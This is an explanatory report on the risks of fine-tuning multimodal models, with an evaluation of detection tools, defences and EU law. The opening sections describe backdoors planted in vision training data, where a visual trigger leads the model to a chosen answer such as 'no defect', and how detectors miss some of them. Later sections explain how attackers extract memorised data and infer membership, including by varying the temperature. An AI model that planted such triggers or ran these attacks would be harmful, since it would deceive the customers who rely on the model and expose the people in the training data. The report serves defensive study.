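| Faint overlay | 54.2 | 9.3 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
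| Wave pattern | 34.2 | 5.7 | 78.1 | 97.6 |
| Slight warping | 59.7 | 9.7 | 90.0 | 97.1 |
| Change in fine detail | 60.0 | 10.1 | 78.2 | 88.3 |

Since 10% of the examples were tampered with, picking examples at random would give about 10% in BYE's second column, so BYE did no better than chance on the four triggers that weren't patches. It caught nearly every patch, but it flagged about 4,300 of the 6,218 examples to do so, most of them clean. On LLaVA-NeXT, it found just 7.4% of the patches. BYE's assumption about concentrated attention may not hold for newer models. However, the people who ran these tests were proposing a replacement for BYE, and different settings might have improved its results.

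TCAP also had failures. After it filtered Qwen3-VL's science file to remove examples with the faint overlay, the retrained model still gave the planted answer to 15.6% of pictures with the trigger, down from 86.2%. On four other datasets, the rate after filtering was below 0.4%. TCAP found only 70.2% of the warped pictures in LLaVA-NeXT's training file.

TCAP can also detect triggers in the question. It found every example that used a fixed greeting as a trigger, but when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, InternVL2.5 still gave the planted answer 23.9% of the time after cleaning.

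TCAP's settings matter for the harder triggers. On the wave pattern, its F1 was 89.7% with ten heads and 62.1% with eight. When it used all layers instead of the last eight, F1 fell to 13.7%. As with BYE, the researchers could compare settings because they knew which examples were tampered with. They tested only files in which 5% to 20% of the examples were tampered with, so the results don't show how well TCAP would find a few planted pictures in a large collection.

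### Using these methods on a customer's data

Both studies planted the same conspicuous phrase as the answer in every tampered example. A customer could find that phrase by sorting the training file by answer, without examining the model's attention. A real attacker would have reason to choose an answer that looks normal, such as "no defect" in the factory's file. Neither study shows that the attention patterns would be equally clear with such an answer.

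BYE and TCAP look for signs of a trigger, which is a different problem from the harmful answers about faces. Neither team tested its method on data that is merely offensive. A text filter may catch offensive answers, but "no defect" contains nothing for it to flag. A company that takes data from outsiders therefore needs to check for both triggers and offensive answers.

BYE and TCAP require access to the model's attention, so a customer can run them on an open-weight model but not on a hosted service that returns only the answers. The provider could run them on customers' files, but would need an additional training run for each suspect file. A provider's safety tests on the finished model are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless they include the trigger.

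A customer that records who supplied each picture and answer can do a more limited check on any service. The factory could train a model without one supplier's photographs, then compare its answers on them with the supplier's. This model hasn't learned to associate the sticker with "no defect", so it may report faults where the supplier recorded none. Honest labelling mistakes would also produce disagreements, and an inspector would have to look at the parts to tell which answer is right.

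## Can private training images leak out of the tuned model?

A tuned multimodal language model can reveal information it learned from a training image, such as a patient's name or the number on a ticket, but it can't output the image itself because it answers in text. Researchers have extracted such details from small document models, though they usually recovered only a small share of the training answers.

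### Who could learn what?

The provider of a hosted service receives the images when the customer uploads them, so its staff don't need to extract them from the model. Only the provider's security and its terms for customer data protect the images from its staff.

Most other people have access only to the model. Suppose a company tunes a model on personnel files that only five managers may open, then lets its whole staff use it. An employee who asks the right question might learn a colleague's salary. If the company puts the model on its website, the public could try the same. Anyone who obtains the weights can also calculate the probability of any answer and try millions of questions without the company noticing.

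Extraction means getting content from the training data, such as a person's salary, out of the model. Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether particular data was in its training set. Membership can be private even though it doesn't reveal the content of a record. If a fertility clinic tunes a model on its patients' scans, anyone who learns that a woman's scan was in the training set also learns that she was a patient.

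### Questions about missing answers

In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) tested whether training data could be extracted from models that answer questions about scanned documents. They used a public collection of letters, reports, tickets and other pages, with about 40,000 training examples. Every answer appears word for word on its page.

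The researchers tuned Donut (176 million parameters), two sizes of Pix2Struct (282 million and 1.3 billion), and PaLI-3 (5 billion). To avoid overfitting, they used the loss on separate validation data to decide when to stop training. The models could therefore still answer questions about new documents, as a working product should.

The researchers then covered the answer on a training page with a white box and asked the original training question. They call a record extractable if the model still gives the right answer:

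model(page without the answer, question) = answer

This simulates an attacker who has a form with one field missing and wants to know what the field contained. The researchers located the answers with text-recognition software, which sometimes missed one, so they checked about 5,400 randomly chosen answers by hand. They dropped those that were still visible and those that anyone could work out from the page, such as the total of a list of amounts, which left 4,654 test answers.

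A model can give a right answer without having memorised it, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, many pages in the collection mention the same few organisations. To separate memorisation from guessing, Pinto and colleagues trained a comparison model of each type on the same data without the test records. They counted a missing answer as memorised if the original model gave it and the comparison model didn't.

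Two training runs can also differ by chance. For Donut and the smaller Pix2Struct, the researchers checked their method with 50 training runs each, arranged so that each test record was in the training data of exactly 25. The score for a record is

P(right answer | record in training) − P(right answer | record not in training)

If 20 of the 25 models trained on a record give its answer and 1 of the other 25 does, the score is 0.80 − 0.04, or 0.76. The answers that the simpler method identified as memorised scored between 0 and 1. For most of them, only models trained on the record could give the answer. Some answers therefore leak after one training run but not after another, so a customer who retrains a model should test it again.

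### Why blurred text encourages memorising

At its highest training resolution, 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, Donut had memorised 63 of the 4,654 answers (1.4%). As the researchers lowered the resolution, the number rose to 109, then 168, then 756 (16%). The memorised personal data was mostly people's names, places such as travel destinations, and serial numbers of tickets or products. Some of it appeared in only one training record.

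Pinto and colleagues think that lower resolution encourages memorising because the model can't read the answers when the text is blurred. It can still give the right answer more often, and so lower the training loss, by associating the answer with that particular page and question.

This matters for a customer who chooses a low-detail setting to save money. OpenAI's low setting would make the text on most full-page scans illegible. The researchers didn't test GPT-4o, but by the same reasoning, this setting could make a document model less accurate and more likely to leak. Cropping each page to the relevant field would avoid the problem and remove other private details from the image.

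PaLI-3 leaked much less. At high resolution, its comparison model could also give most of the extractable answers, and none of the memorised ones contained personal data. PaLI-3 often answered from general knowledge, for example by working out an ambiguous acronym from the topic of the page. It was also the most accurate on new documents, scoring 87.6 on a measure that gives partial credit for near matches, compared with 76.6 for the best Pix2Struct and 67.5 for the best Donut.

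The researchers suggest that better pre-training reduces the need to memorise. How the training loss works supports this, because a model that can already read an answer gives it a high probability, so the record produces only a small gradient. But PaLI-3 also differs from the other models in size and design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

All of these models are old, and even PaLI-3 is smaller than many of the open models that customers now tune. Current models read better, which should reduce memorising, but they also have more weights to store details in. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about a newer model, Gemma 3. After LoRA tuning on pictures of invented people, it could name some of them from written descriptions alone. The training was meant to teach the names, so the experiment doesn't measure accidental leakage, but it shows that a text prompt can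 draw out a fact learned from a picture.

### What an attacker needs to know

An attacker rarely has a perfect copy of the page and the exact training question. When Pinto and colleagues removed all the text from each page, leaving only its layout and pictures, the number of memorised answers fell from 63 to 26 for Donut and from about 94 to 27 for Pix2Struct. Most of the personal data that could still be extracted had appeared more than six times in the training data.

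Rewording the question also reduced the number of answers, though several personal details that had appeared only once still came out. Rotating or shifting the page had less effect, and changing its brightness had the least.

Donut gave 4 memorised answers and Pix2Struct gave 21, including names and dates, when prompted with the exact question and an unrelated page. Neither gave any when prompted with the right page and an unrelated question, so knowing the question helps an attacker more than having the page. Many customers use one standard question throughout the training file, such as "What is the patient's name?", which an attacker could easily guess. But a question that thousands of records share can't identify one patient, so the attacker would also need something from the page.

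These tests cover only the answers in the training file. The training loss doesn't directly reward the model for reproducing other details in a picture, such as a name on an envelope in the background, so those details may be less likely to leak, but the tests don't measure this.

### Teaching the model to abstain

The most effective defence in the study was to add a second copy of every training record, with the answer blanked out of the picture and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the target. The model then learns to check whether the information is on the page. This cut the number of memorised answers to two for Donut and zero for the other models, and no personal data leaked in the main test. It also raised the models' scores on new documents by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

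The protection wasn't complete. When the researchers made the blanked pages brighter, Donut gave six memorised answers, one of them personal. They also warn that a model's refusal to answer might suggest that a document was in the training file.

Their other defences reworded each question before it reached the model or added random characters to it. These left 26 to 38 of Donut's memorised answers and lowered its score on new documents by 3.1 to 12.5 points.

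On any service, a customer can train a model to abstain, because this requires only extra records in the training file. Doing so roughly doubles the cost of training. The customer also needs to know where each answer appears in the picture, which is easier for a printed form than for a medical scan.

### When a document's design identifies someone

In *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model tuned on invoices could reveal which suppliers had sent them. Their model used both the page image and the text that software had extracted from it. They removed the supplier's name and related clues from both, then asked the model who had issued the invoice.

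The model named the right supplier in 3.55% of cases when the training file included other invoices from that supplier, and in 0.17% of cases when it did not. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, the figures were 4.66% and zero. Because the test invoices were new, the model must have linked the names to features that a supplier's invoices share, such as their layout.

Pinto and colleagues classify this as generalisation rather than memorisation, because the model applies a pattern from many records to a new one. The distinction would probably not matter to the supplier. Even if a customer removed every duplicate page from its training data, the tuned model could still reveal who the customer does business with.

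### Was this record in the training file?

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which examples LLaVA had seen during visual instruction tuning. Their attacker has a picture, a question and the desired answer, and sees only the model's text output. The attacker asks the question and measures how similar the model's answer is to the desired one. The similarity should be higher for members, the records in the training set.

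Hu and colleagues measured success with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, this simple attack had an AUC of 0.57, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They attribute the weak result to the size of the training set and the small number of passes through it.

They then tested sets of records that were either all in the training file or all absent from it. Averaging scores across a set reduces the effect of chance, but averaging alone doesn't help much when the set is small. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the records were independent, averaging five scores would raise the AUC only from 0.57 to about 0.65.

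The attack therefore also uses temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Many services let users adjust it. If z_j is the model's score for token j, its probability at temperature T is

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

The sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. In the paper's example, the correct token starts with a probability of 0.93 for a member, because training has raised its score far above the others. At a higher temperature, that probability falls to 0.17. For a non-member, several tokens have similar scores, so the probability falls only from 0.29 to 0.13. The attacker can't see these probabilities but can see how quickly the answers drift away from the desired one as the temperature rises.

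In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker trains a copy of the model on similar data. Since the attacker knows which records the copy has seen, they train a small classifier to recognise training records from the model's behaviour at 16 temperatures, then apply it to the target model. On LLaVA, the attack reached an AUC above 0.8 with sets of five records and an accuracy of about 90% with sets of ten.

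The attack worked less well on MiniGPT-4, whose instruction tuning trains only the projector. Its accuracy there was 88.5% with sets of 40 records. It worked better on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA than on the 7-billion-parameter version. Both results fit the researchers' view that models with more trainable weights overfit more. Attackers who couldn't train a copy generally needed larger sets. In one weaker method, which uses only the pictures, the attacker asks for several descriptions of each picture and checks how similar they are, since descriptions of pictures from the training set should vary less.

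Medical training data can realistically contain sets of related records. Hu and colleagues give the example of a lung-cancer patient who has frequent X-rays, each with a diagnosis that mentions the cancer. If a hospital's training file includes all of these, an attacker could test for them as a small set. But the attacker must already have the X-rays, and someone who also has the diagnoses would learn little about the patient's health. The risk is greater if the attacker has only the X-rays and knows that the hospital tuned the model on cancer patients.

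The same method can help people whose data a company has used without permission. A photographer, for example, could test a whole collection of pictures at once. The test remained fairly successful even when a set mixed training and non-training data, as long as the smaller group made up less than a fifth of the set.

A customer's tuned model could leak more than LLaVA did, because small datasets and repeated passes both encourage overfitting. A file of 1,000 pictures is much smaller than LLaVA's 158,000 examples, and a customer may train on it for more passes.

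### Newer evidence on single images

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported much better results with one picture at a time in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*. They assumed that a model describes its training pictures more accurately than other pictures. They asked a model to describe a picture, then measured how well the description matched it using CLIP, a separate model that represents pictures and text as comparable vectors. On 300 training pictures and 300 other pictures, the AUC for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.82. It fell to 0.76 on a larger test set.

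An AUC of 0.82 still leaves many errors. At a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, the attack found 9% of members. Suppose a hospital tuned a model on scans from 1,000 of 100,000 local patients. An attacker who tested everyone's scans at that threshold would correctly flag 90 patients and wrongly flag 990, so about 8% of the flags would be right. With a looser threshold based on 60 known non-members, the attack found 90% of members but also flagged about half of the non-members.

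The result also conflicts with the earlier study, in which Hu and colleagues found a similar measure of how well pictures and text match useless on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The choice of test pictures may explain the difference. Hu's team split a single collection at random for LLaVA, so its members and non-members were alike. Li's team used non-members from after January 2024, which may also have differed from the members in age and source. If LLaVA or CLIP handles older pictures better for reasons unrelated to membership, the attack would look more successful than it is.

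Li and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, on 200 pictures and found an AUC of about 0.74 for both. The newer pictures postdate the models' training cut-offs, but the older ones may not have been in the training data either. Both models are now old, and the test concerned the developers' training data, not a customer's tuning file. The study is a good reason to take attacks on single pictures more seriously than an AUC of 0.57 would suggest, but it doesn't establish that an outsider could reliably tell whether a particular picture was used to tune a customer's model.

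### Differentially private training

The defences so far work against particular attacks. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single training record can change what a model outputs, whatever method an attacker uses. In *Dual-Priv Pruning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) apply it to multimodal models using the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two training files that differ by one image-text pair. A randomised training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes S,

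P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

For example, S could be all the tuned models that reveal a certain patient's number when asked a certain question. Suppose training without the patient's record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, adding the record can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, so a smaller ε gives much stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, which the researchers set to about one divided by the number of records. For a file of 10,000 records, this raises either limit by about 100 in a million.

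The usual method changes each training step in two ways. First, the software calculates a separate gradient g for each record and shortens it if it is longer than a chosen limit C:

clipped gradient = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No single record in a batch of 12 can then shift the average gradient by more than 1/12. Before updating the weights, the software adds random noise to the average to hide each record's remaining influence.

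Both changes take a lot of computing resources in a multimodal model. Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch, while private training has to find the size of each record's gradient before combining the gradients. This takes more memory, and the hundreds of image tokens per picture increase memory use further. Text models can use a shortcut called ghost clipping, but Wei and colleagues argue that it depends on the sequential structure of text and doesn't suit image features.

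Noise is also a bigger problem in larger models. The software adds noise to every trainable weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trainable weights. Training 100 million weights instead of 1 million makes the noise ten times as long, but each clipped gradient is still no longer than C. LoRA helps because it trains fewer weights.

Dual-Priv Pruning reduces both problems. Before training, it keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder and merges the rest into a few summary tokens, leaving about 40% of the original number. During training, it adds noise to the gradients, then updates only the 80% of weight blocks with the largest noisy gradients. This selection doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the noisy gradients. In one comparison, the method used about 14% less memory than standard private training.

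The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, except for the radiology questions, where it shows accuracy for a medical version of that model. All runs used LoRA at rank 128.

| Task | Standard private training, ε = 1 | Dual-Priv Pruning, ε = 1 | Standard training, no privacy | Dual-Priv Pruning, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 81.5 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 84.6 |
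| Text in photographs | 34.5 | 34.7 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Questions about scenes | 38.6 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| High-resolution pictures | 35.4 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 42.2 |
| Radiology questions | 47.3 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 47.9 |

Privacy seems to reduce accuracy very little here, except with standard private training on high-resolution pictures. But some private models did better than their non-private counterparts, although noise should normally make a model worse. On the science questions, standard private training also scored lower at ε = 3 (78.8%) than at ε = 1, which requires more noise. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance, and the tables give no margins of error. They also leave out the untuned model's scores, so they don't show how much the private models learned. The results suggest that private tuning is practical on these tasks, but they don't establish how much accuracy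 is lost.

A membership inference attack on a model tuned on 3,000 medical images with ε = 1 did little better than guessing.

A customer has to decide what counts as one record. The guarantee in this study covers one image-text pair, but a patient may have several scans in the file. With δ = 0, five scans from one patient could make an outcome up to e^(5ε) times as likely. At ε = 1, that is 148 times, compared with 2.7 times for a single scan. To protect the patient fully, the software would have to clip the combined contribution of all their scans. Tito and colleagues applied the same principle to invoices, aiming to protect the supplier instead of a single invoice.

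### Private examples without tuning

A model can also reveal examples in its prompt, even if its weights are unchanged. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) describes a tax-preparation service whose example documents contain Social Security numbers, addresses and incomes. A user could try to get the model to repeat these details.

An alternative method turns hundreds of private examples into a set of averages. The software divides the examples into groups, with each example appearing only once. It runs the model on each group, records the outputs of the attention heads at the final token, and clips them separately in each layer. Then it averages the clipped outputs across the groups and adds noise. When a user asks a question, the software replaces the outputs of certain heads with these noisy averages, which steers the model towards the task.

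The amount of noise depends on how far one example can shift the average. For m groups, L layers and a clipping limit C, that distance is at most

√L × C / m

With 32 layers and C = 1, this is about 0.057 for 100 groups and about 0.014 for 400, so more examples allow the same protection with less noise. The software adds the noise only once and never needs the private examples again, so the customer can answer any number of questions without weakening the guarantee.

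On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the method scored 50% at ε = 1 (49% in the paper's introduction). The same approach scored 55% without privacy, and the model scored 35% without examples, so the private version kept about three-quarters of the improvement from adding examples. Ngong and colleagues used models older than Qwen3-VL and did not compare the method with fine-tuning, so a customer can't tell from this result which of the two would be more accurate. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most hosted services.

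### What a customer can do

The simplest protection is to remove private details from both the picture and the desired answer before training. Blacking out a name only in the picture could make a leak more likely, because the model can no longer read the name and has to memorise it from the answer. If the task requires reading names, the customer can put an invented name in both places. OpenAI excludes pictures with people, but customers still need to remove private details because a scanned form can contain a name and address without showing anyone. Someone should also check a sample of the redacted pictures by eye, because text-recognition software can miss some occurrences of a private detail, as it did in Pinto's experiment.

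Removing duplicates also helps. Earlier research on text and image generators found that models reproduce a training example more readily if it appears many times. A search for identical files can miss duplicates, because the same form may have been scanned twice or saved at two sizes. Removing every duplicate still wouldn't prevent all leaks, because some of the personal details that Donut and Pix2Struct revealed had appeared only once in the training data.

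Fewer passes through the file should reduce overfitting and so weaken the signal that membership inference relies on. If the service saves a version after each pass, the customer can choose the earliest one that does the job well enough. Pinto's models leaked even with early stopping, so the customer should test for leaks as well as accuracy.

The customer can test for leaks inexpensively by adding a few invented records to the training file, such as tickets with random serial numbers. After training, the customer shows the model the same tickets with the numbers blanked out and asks for the numbers. A model is very unlikely to guess a long random number, so a right answer would be strong evidence of memorising. A model that reveals none of the numbers could still reveal other records, particularly ones that appear more often in the training file.

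Access to the model should match access to the data. If only five managers may read the personnel files, only those five should use a model tuned on them, unless the customer has removed the private details or trained the model with differential privacy. A firm that works for several clients can tune a separate model for each, so that one client can't extract another's data. With LoRA, each separate model adds only a small file. These files need the same protection as the original images, because anyone with a client's file and the base model can query the tuned model without limit.

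For a model that the public can use, Hu and colleagues suggest fixing the temperature or restricting its range. This would block their strongest attack, but one of their weaker attacks needs only a single temperature, and the attack on single pictures needs only a description. The customer can also hide token probabilities, limit requests, and watch for users who repeatedly submit similar forms with missing fields.

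Deleting a picture from the training file doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Hu and colleagues note that methods for erasing specific data from a trained vision-language model are still largely unexplored. A customer who has to remove someone's pictures should therefore delete them from the file, train again from the base model, and withdraw every copy of the old version.

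## Who checks a customised model, and who is responsible for it?

On a hosted service, the provider runs automatic safety checks before and after training. The customer has to test whether the model performs its task, and is responsible for how it uses the model. A customer that tunes an open-weight model has to do all the checking itself.

### From upload to use at OpenAI

OpenAI can drop individual images from a training file, such as pictures of people, or reject the whole file. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer who wanted to tune GPT-4.1 mini reported that OpenAI had refused a file for containing too many examples that violated its policies. The customer had already run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, and it had flagged nothing. There is only the customer's word that the file was harmless, but passing the public tool evidently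 doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will accept a file. Researchers have also found that people can get harmful training data past OpenAI's screening.

After training, OpenAI tests the model's answers in 13 categories. Eight cover hate, hateful threats, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, sexual content about minors, instructions for self-harm and expressions of intent to self-harm. The other five are illicit acts, propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and two grades of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold. If the model fails any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which one it failed. The customer can then add training examples and try again. OpenAI suggests using its Model Spec, a public document of rules and examples for its models' behaviour, to decide what to add.

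A customised model that passes the checks can go into use. When it launched vision fine-tuning, OpenAI said it continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them.

OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test requests, or specify whether any requests include images. The last omission matters most for vision fine-tuning. Gulati and Raval's rank-8 version of Gemma 3, for example, did badly mainly on questions with images, so a model like it could pass a text-only test. The categories also leave out wrong answers on the customer's task, lost abilities and backdoors.

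A model close to a threshold could pass one test and fail the next by chance. Suppose OpenAI blocks any model that fails more than five of the 100 test requests in a category. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 4% of the time would be blocked about one time in five. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed, although a version trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply in the thread mentioned an update from OpenAI to prevent the problem, so the cause was probably a fault in the test rather than chance.

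### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm when customers fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4. Microsoft first examines the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks the model if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Customers don't pay for a run that fails either check. The description doesn't specify the acceptable rate or mention images.

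Microsoft runs the tests in a private workspace in the customer's region and records only whether the model is deployable. This limits how far the customer's data spreads, but an auditor who later wants to know how close the model came to failing will find no record of its answers.

Customers can't change the thresholds, even for a legitimate purpose. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed because Microsoft had flagged 70 instances of violence in the data. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to train a classifier. It had permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models, but this didn't cover the checks on training data. An insurer could have the same problem with claim forms that describe assaults or fatal accidents.

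Google's tuning documentation leaves more of the work to the customer. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation after training, but the customer has to switch it on, and it is available only as a preview in one American region. It is unclear whether Google also runs its own safety test on each tuned model. Google Cloud does apply filters to its Gemini models that customers can't configure. These filters have an advantage over safety training because tuning changes the model's weights but not a separate filter. However, a filter for harmful content won't detect that a model has misread an amount of money.

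Google also appears to accept some training images that OpenAI would drop. Google Cloud's sample data for tuning Gemini on images includes a picture whose desired answer describes a man in a denim jacket standing on a road.

### What the customer has to test

OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations, but it is closing Evals, the platform it built for this. According to its deprecation schedule, existing tests will become read-only on 31 October 2026 and the platform will shut down on 30 November, more than five weeks before customers lose the ability to train new models. OpenAI directs customers to another testing tool, Promptfoo.

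Whatever tool it uses, the customer needs to test the new task, the abilities it wants to keep, refusals and leakage. For example, an insurer might tune a model on 2,000 scanned claim forms to extract the policy number, the date, the amount claimed and the cause of the loss. A small team could carry out the plan below in perhaps two weeks. The numbers are reasonable choices for this case, not an industry standard.

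| Test | Material | What should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| New forms | 300 forms from later months, 100 of them from an office absent from the training file | No clear gain over the untuned model with a good prompt, or poor results at the new office |
| Other work | 100 letters to summarise and 100 questions about photographs of damage | A loss of more than 5 points compared with the untuned model |
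| Refusals | 300 harmful requests, each asked as text alone, with a claim form and with an everyday photograph; 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous | A clear rise in harmful answers, or in refusals of the harmless requests |
| Leakage | 50 invented forms added to the training file, and 200 real training forms, all with the key details blanked out for the test | Any invented number, or more real names than the untuned model can guess |

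A claim often runs to several pages. If one page is in the training file and another is in the test, the score will be too high, so the insurer should split the data by claim rather than by page. It should also score each field separately, because a wrong amount costs more than a wrong date. Some of the test forms should have empty fields, to show whether the model marks a missing policy number as missing or generates a false one.

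Because both models read the same 300 forms, the insurer can detect a small gain more easily. It needs to look only at the forms that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the tuned model alone is right on 30 forms and the untuned model alone on 12. If the two were equally accurate, each of those 42 forms would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred.

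Rare failures need more tests than common ones. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in the test could therefore still answer about one in a hundred harmful requests. After 100 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, so the insurer should ask all 300 requests in each of the three forms instead of dividing them into groups of 100.

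The harmless requests should come from the insurer's own work. A claimant may describe a stabbing, a house fire or a relative's suicide, and a model that refuses to read such a form is useless for that claim. Some of the harmful requests should ask for the answer as fields, because the tuned model normally returns fields rather than sentences.

The insurer should write down its limits before it sees any results. It should also keep the 300 forms away from whoever chooses the training settings, because picking the best of ten versions on the same forms favours a version that was just lucky. If the model is retrained, the insurer should repeat the whole plan. If the provider changes its image processing or a new claim form comes into use, the insurer should repeat at least the first test. Once the model is in use, a member of staff could check 50 forms a week against the scans, which would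 catch gradual changes in the documents that the original test couldn't include.

### When does tuning make the customer a provider under EU law?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents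 and protect the model against theft.

Under the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the modification has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

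Ordinary tuning doesn't come close. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the training processes. Tuning leaves N almost unchanged, so the comparison depends on the tokens. Qwen Team pre-trained Qwen3-VL on about 2.2 trillion of them. A customer who trained it on 50,000 pictures, at 830 tokens per example and with three passes, would process 124.5 million tokens. That is about 0.006% of the original number, and the customer would need almost 6,000 times as many to reach a third. The true share is even smaller, because developers had trained the underlying language model on text before those 2.2 trillion tokens.

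Customers of a closed model usually don't know how much computation its developer used to train it. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the 50,000 pictures takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times less than the lower limit.

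A customer that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. For a model with systemic risk, however, the customer would take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk and would have to notify the Commission.

When a customer fine-tunes a model on a hosted service, the provider could count as the one who modifies it. The Commission wants to decide this case by case. It names control of the weights as an important factor and gives tuning through a provider's interface as an example. If OpenAI, which keeps the weights, counted as the modifier, the tuning might fall under the duties it already has for its own model, because the Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

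The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes, as Gulati and Raval's short training run on Gemma 3 showed. But the Commission is looking for risks that could spread across the EU market, and one company's badly tuned inspection tool is unlikely to pose one. The Commission acknowledges few modifications currently meet its criterion and expects it may have to revise its approach as customers use more computation.

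The guidelines also don't bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

### Duties for the application

A customer to whom the duties for models don't apply can still have duties for the application it builds, which the Act calls an AI system. According to the European Commission, a company that builds a model into a system, then sells the system or puts it into service in the EU, may be the provider of that system.

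The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. They were due to take effect for most of these systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products that already fall under EU safety law. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, were generally not postponed, and most have applied since August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

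Which rules apply depends far more on how the model is used than on how it was tuned. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An insurer that uses its tuned model only to copy fields from forms into a database probably falls outside that category. If it later uses the same model to help price someone's health insurance, the high-risk rules would probably apply, even if the model hasn't been retrained.

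### Personal data in the tuned model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to training images that identify people, and it may also apply to the tuned model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national data protection authorities coordinate, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that the Board counts every stage before deployment as development of the model. A customer's tuning run would therefore count as development.

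The Board holds that a model can contain personal data even though it consists of numbers. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that the Board doesn't think models trained on personal data can always count as anonymous. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024), the authorities have to judge this case by case. Much depends on how easily someone could identify people from the model or extract their data by asking it questions. The insurer can therefore also use its leakage test as evidence for the regulator. Pinto and colleagues' results with Donut show why an insurer can't assume that its model is anonymous.

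Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* lists the measures an authority can take if the insurer had no legal right to train on the claim forms. The authority can order the insurer to erase the unlawful part of the training data or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. If the insurer keeps using the model and it still contains personal data, the authority must assess separately whether that use is lawful.

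Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models* relays the Board's advice that a company buying a tuned model from someone else should still check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. If the seller has made the model truly anonymous, its later use may fall outside the GDPR. This would help the insurer little, because every new claim form it gives the model contains personal data, and the GDPR applies to that data.

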